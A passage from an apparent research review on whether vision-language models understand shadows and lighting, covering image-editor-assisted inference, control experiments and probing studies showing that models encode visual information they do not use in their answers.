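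*Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* (Esfahani, Salem and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in models trained to recognise physical errors in rendered scenes, including wrong shadows and missing reflections. LLaVA-1.5 scored 64.0% at naming the type of error in new scenes, but only 40.8% when the researchers created the same errors by a different method. Much of what the model seemed to know about physics was therefore specific to how the training pictures had been made.

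### Borrowing a shadow from an image generator

Morita and colleagues then let the vision-language models use an image editor, FLUX.1-Kontext. Each vision-language model prompted the editor to add a shadow without specifying its direction, then read the direction from the edited image. The open models' average inference score rose from 35.6% to 58.9%, and Gemma-4-31B's rose from 42.0% to 79.7%.

Controls on ten of the models show that the improvement came from the direction of the inserted shadow. When the team inserted shadows with random directions, the answers matched the true direction 30.7% of the time, which is about chance. The score was 67.9% with the original shadow and 65.0% with the editor's own shadow. Human judges, who did not know the right answers, found that the editor had drawn the shadow in the correct general direction in 85.9% of the scenes. Three other image generators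 also did far better than chance, including Nano Banana Pro, the model behind Vision Banana.

The same method raised the average score for picking the correct picture from 51.4% to 73.5%, but this gain may not come from the drawn shadow. The editor starts from the shadow-free picture, which shows the object in its original position. In the wrong candidate, the object is mirrored along with its shadow and usually stands somewhere else, so a language model could find the match by comparing only the objects. Repeating the task with the shadow-free picture as the guide would show how much of the gain depends on the drawn shadow. This problem doesn't affect the inference result.

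The editor might also copy the direction of other shadows in the scene. This works well in sunlight, where shadows on level ground are parallel, and people may often do the same. It fails near a lamp because shadows point away from the lamp in different directions. If the lamp stands between two bottles, for example, their shadows point in opposite directions, so copying the direction of one would make the other point the wrong way. Testing an editor on such scenes would show whether it infers the light's position or only copies other shadows.

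### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

Morita and colleagues conclude that vision-language models lack knowledge about shadows that image generators have. They attribute the difference to training, in which generators have to draw plausible shadows and models that only write text about pictures do not. This explanation is plausible, but wrong answers alone cannot show that the knowledge is missing, because a model may have the information in its activations and fail to use it when it answers.

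In *Anchored, Not Graded*, Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) showed vision-language models two dotted surfaces meeting at an angle and asked for the surfaces' slant. The only cue was how the dots changed in size and shape across the picture. The models kept answering with the same few values, such as 0° or 45°, whatever the true slant. Yet linear probes could recover the slant from the visual features that three of the models pass to their language component, with an R² between 0.83 and 0.89. Fine-tuning one model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, reduced the average error of its written answers from 48.3° to 4.7°, so the language component could learn to use the information.

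The test was easy for the probes in one respect, because the training and test pictures showed the same 200 combinations of slant, shape and field of view, with new dots each time. The results therefore do not show that the probes would work on slants outside this range, which is where the readouts on Ding's patterned floors had difficulty. Even so, information about the slant was available in the models for exactly the pictures they got wrong.

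These models may often fail to use information they have encoded. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) used probes to test whether models had encoded the evidence needed to answer questions about an object's colour, material or shape. They estimate that LLaVA had encoded this evidence for 84.4% of the questions it got wrong, and Qwen for 70.0% of its own. After allowing for probe errors, the figures are at least 77.5% and 61.0%.

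*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how a model can lose a correct answer between its intermediate layers and its output. It used pictures in which the number of things to count differs from the familiar number. When a Qwen model gave the familiar number, a probe at an intermediate layer had favoured the correct one in 49.8% of cases for a small version and 62.5% for a larger one. In later layers, the familiar number replaced it. The fixed answers on ShadowBench could arise in the same way, with "right" as a default that overrides a weak signal about the light.

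To find out, one could train a probe to predict the direction of the missing shadow from the model's visual features for ShadowBench's shadow-free pictures, and test it on new scenes. If the probe were much more accurate than the model's answers, the features would contain information that the model doesn't use in its answers. A well-tuned probe that did no better than chance would support Morita and colleagues' explanation. The probe would need the same kind of baseline as Ding's, such as a classifier that sees only a blurred copy of the scene. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) also cautions that probes can overstate how much a vision-language model relies on a picture unless the tester repeats the measurement with the picture removed.

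Image generators allow a closer comparison because errors in the light they paint can be measured in degrees, as a probe's errors can. While FLUX.1 Fill paints a sphere, a probe could estimate the light's direction from activations for parts of the image outside the sphere. Suppose the true light is 36° to the side and the painted light is 20° to the side. If the probe also gives 20°, the model's estimate of the room's lighting is probably already biased, and the sphere's shading follows that estimate. A probe estimate of 36° would mean that the activations contained more accurate information than the model used to paint the sphere. To test whether the painted light depends on the estimate at all, researchers could shift the activations until the probe gives a different angle, then check whether the shading on the sphere turns to match.
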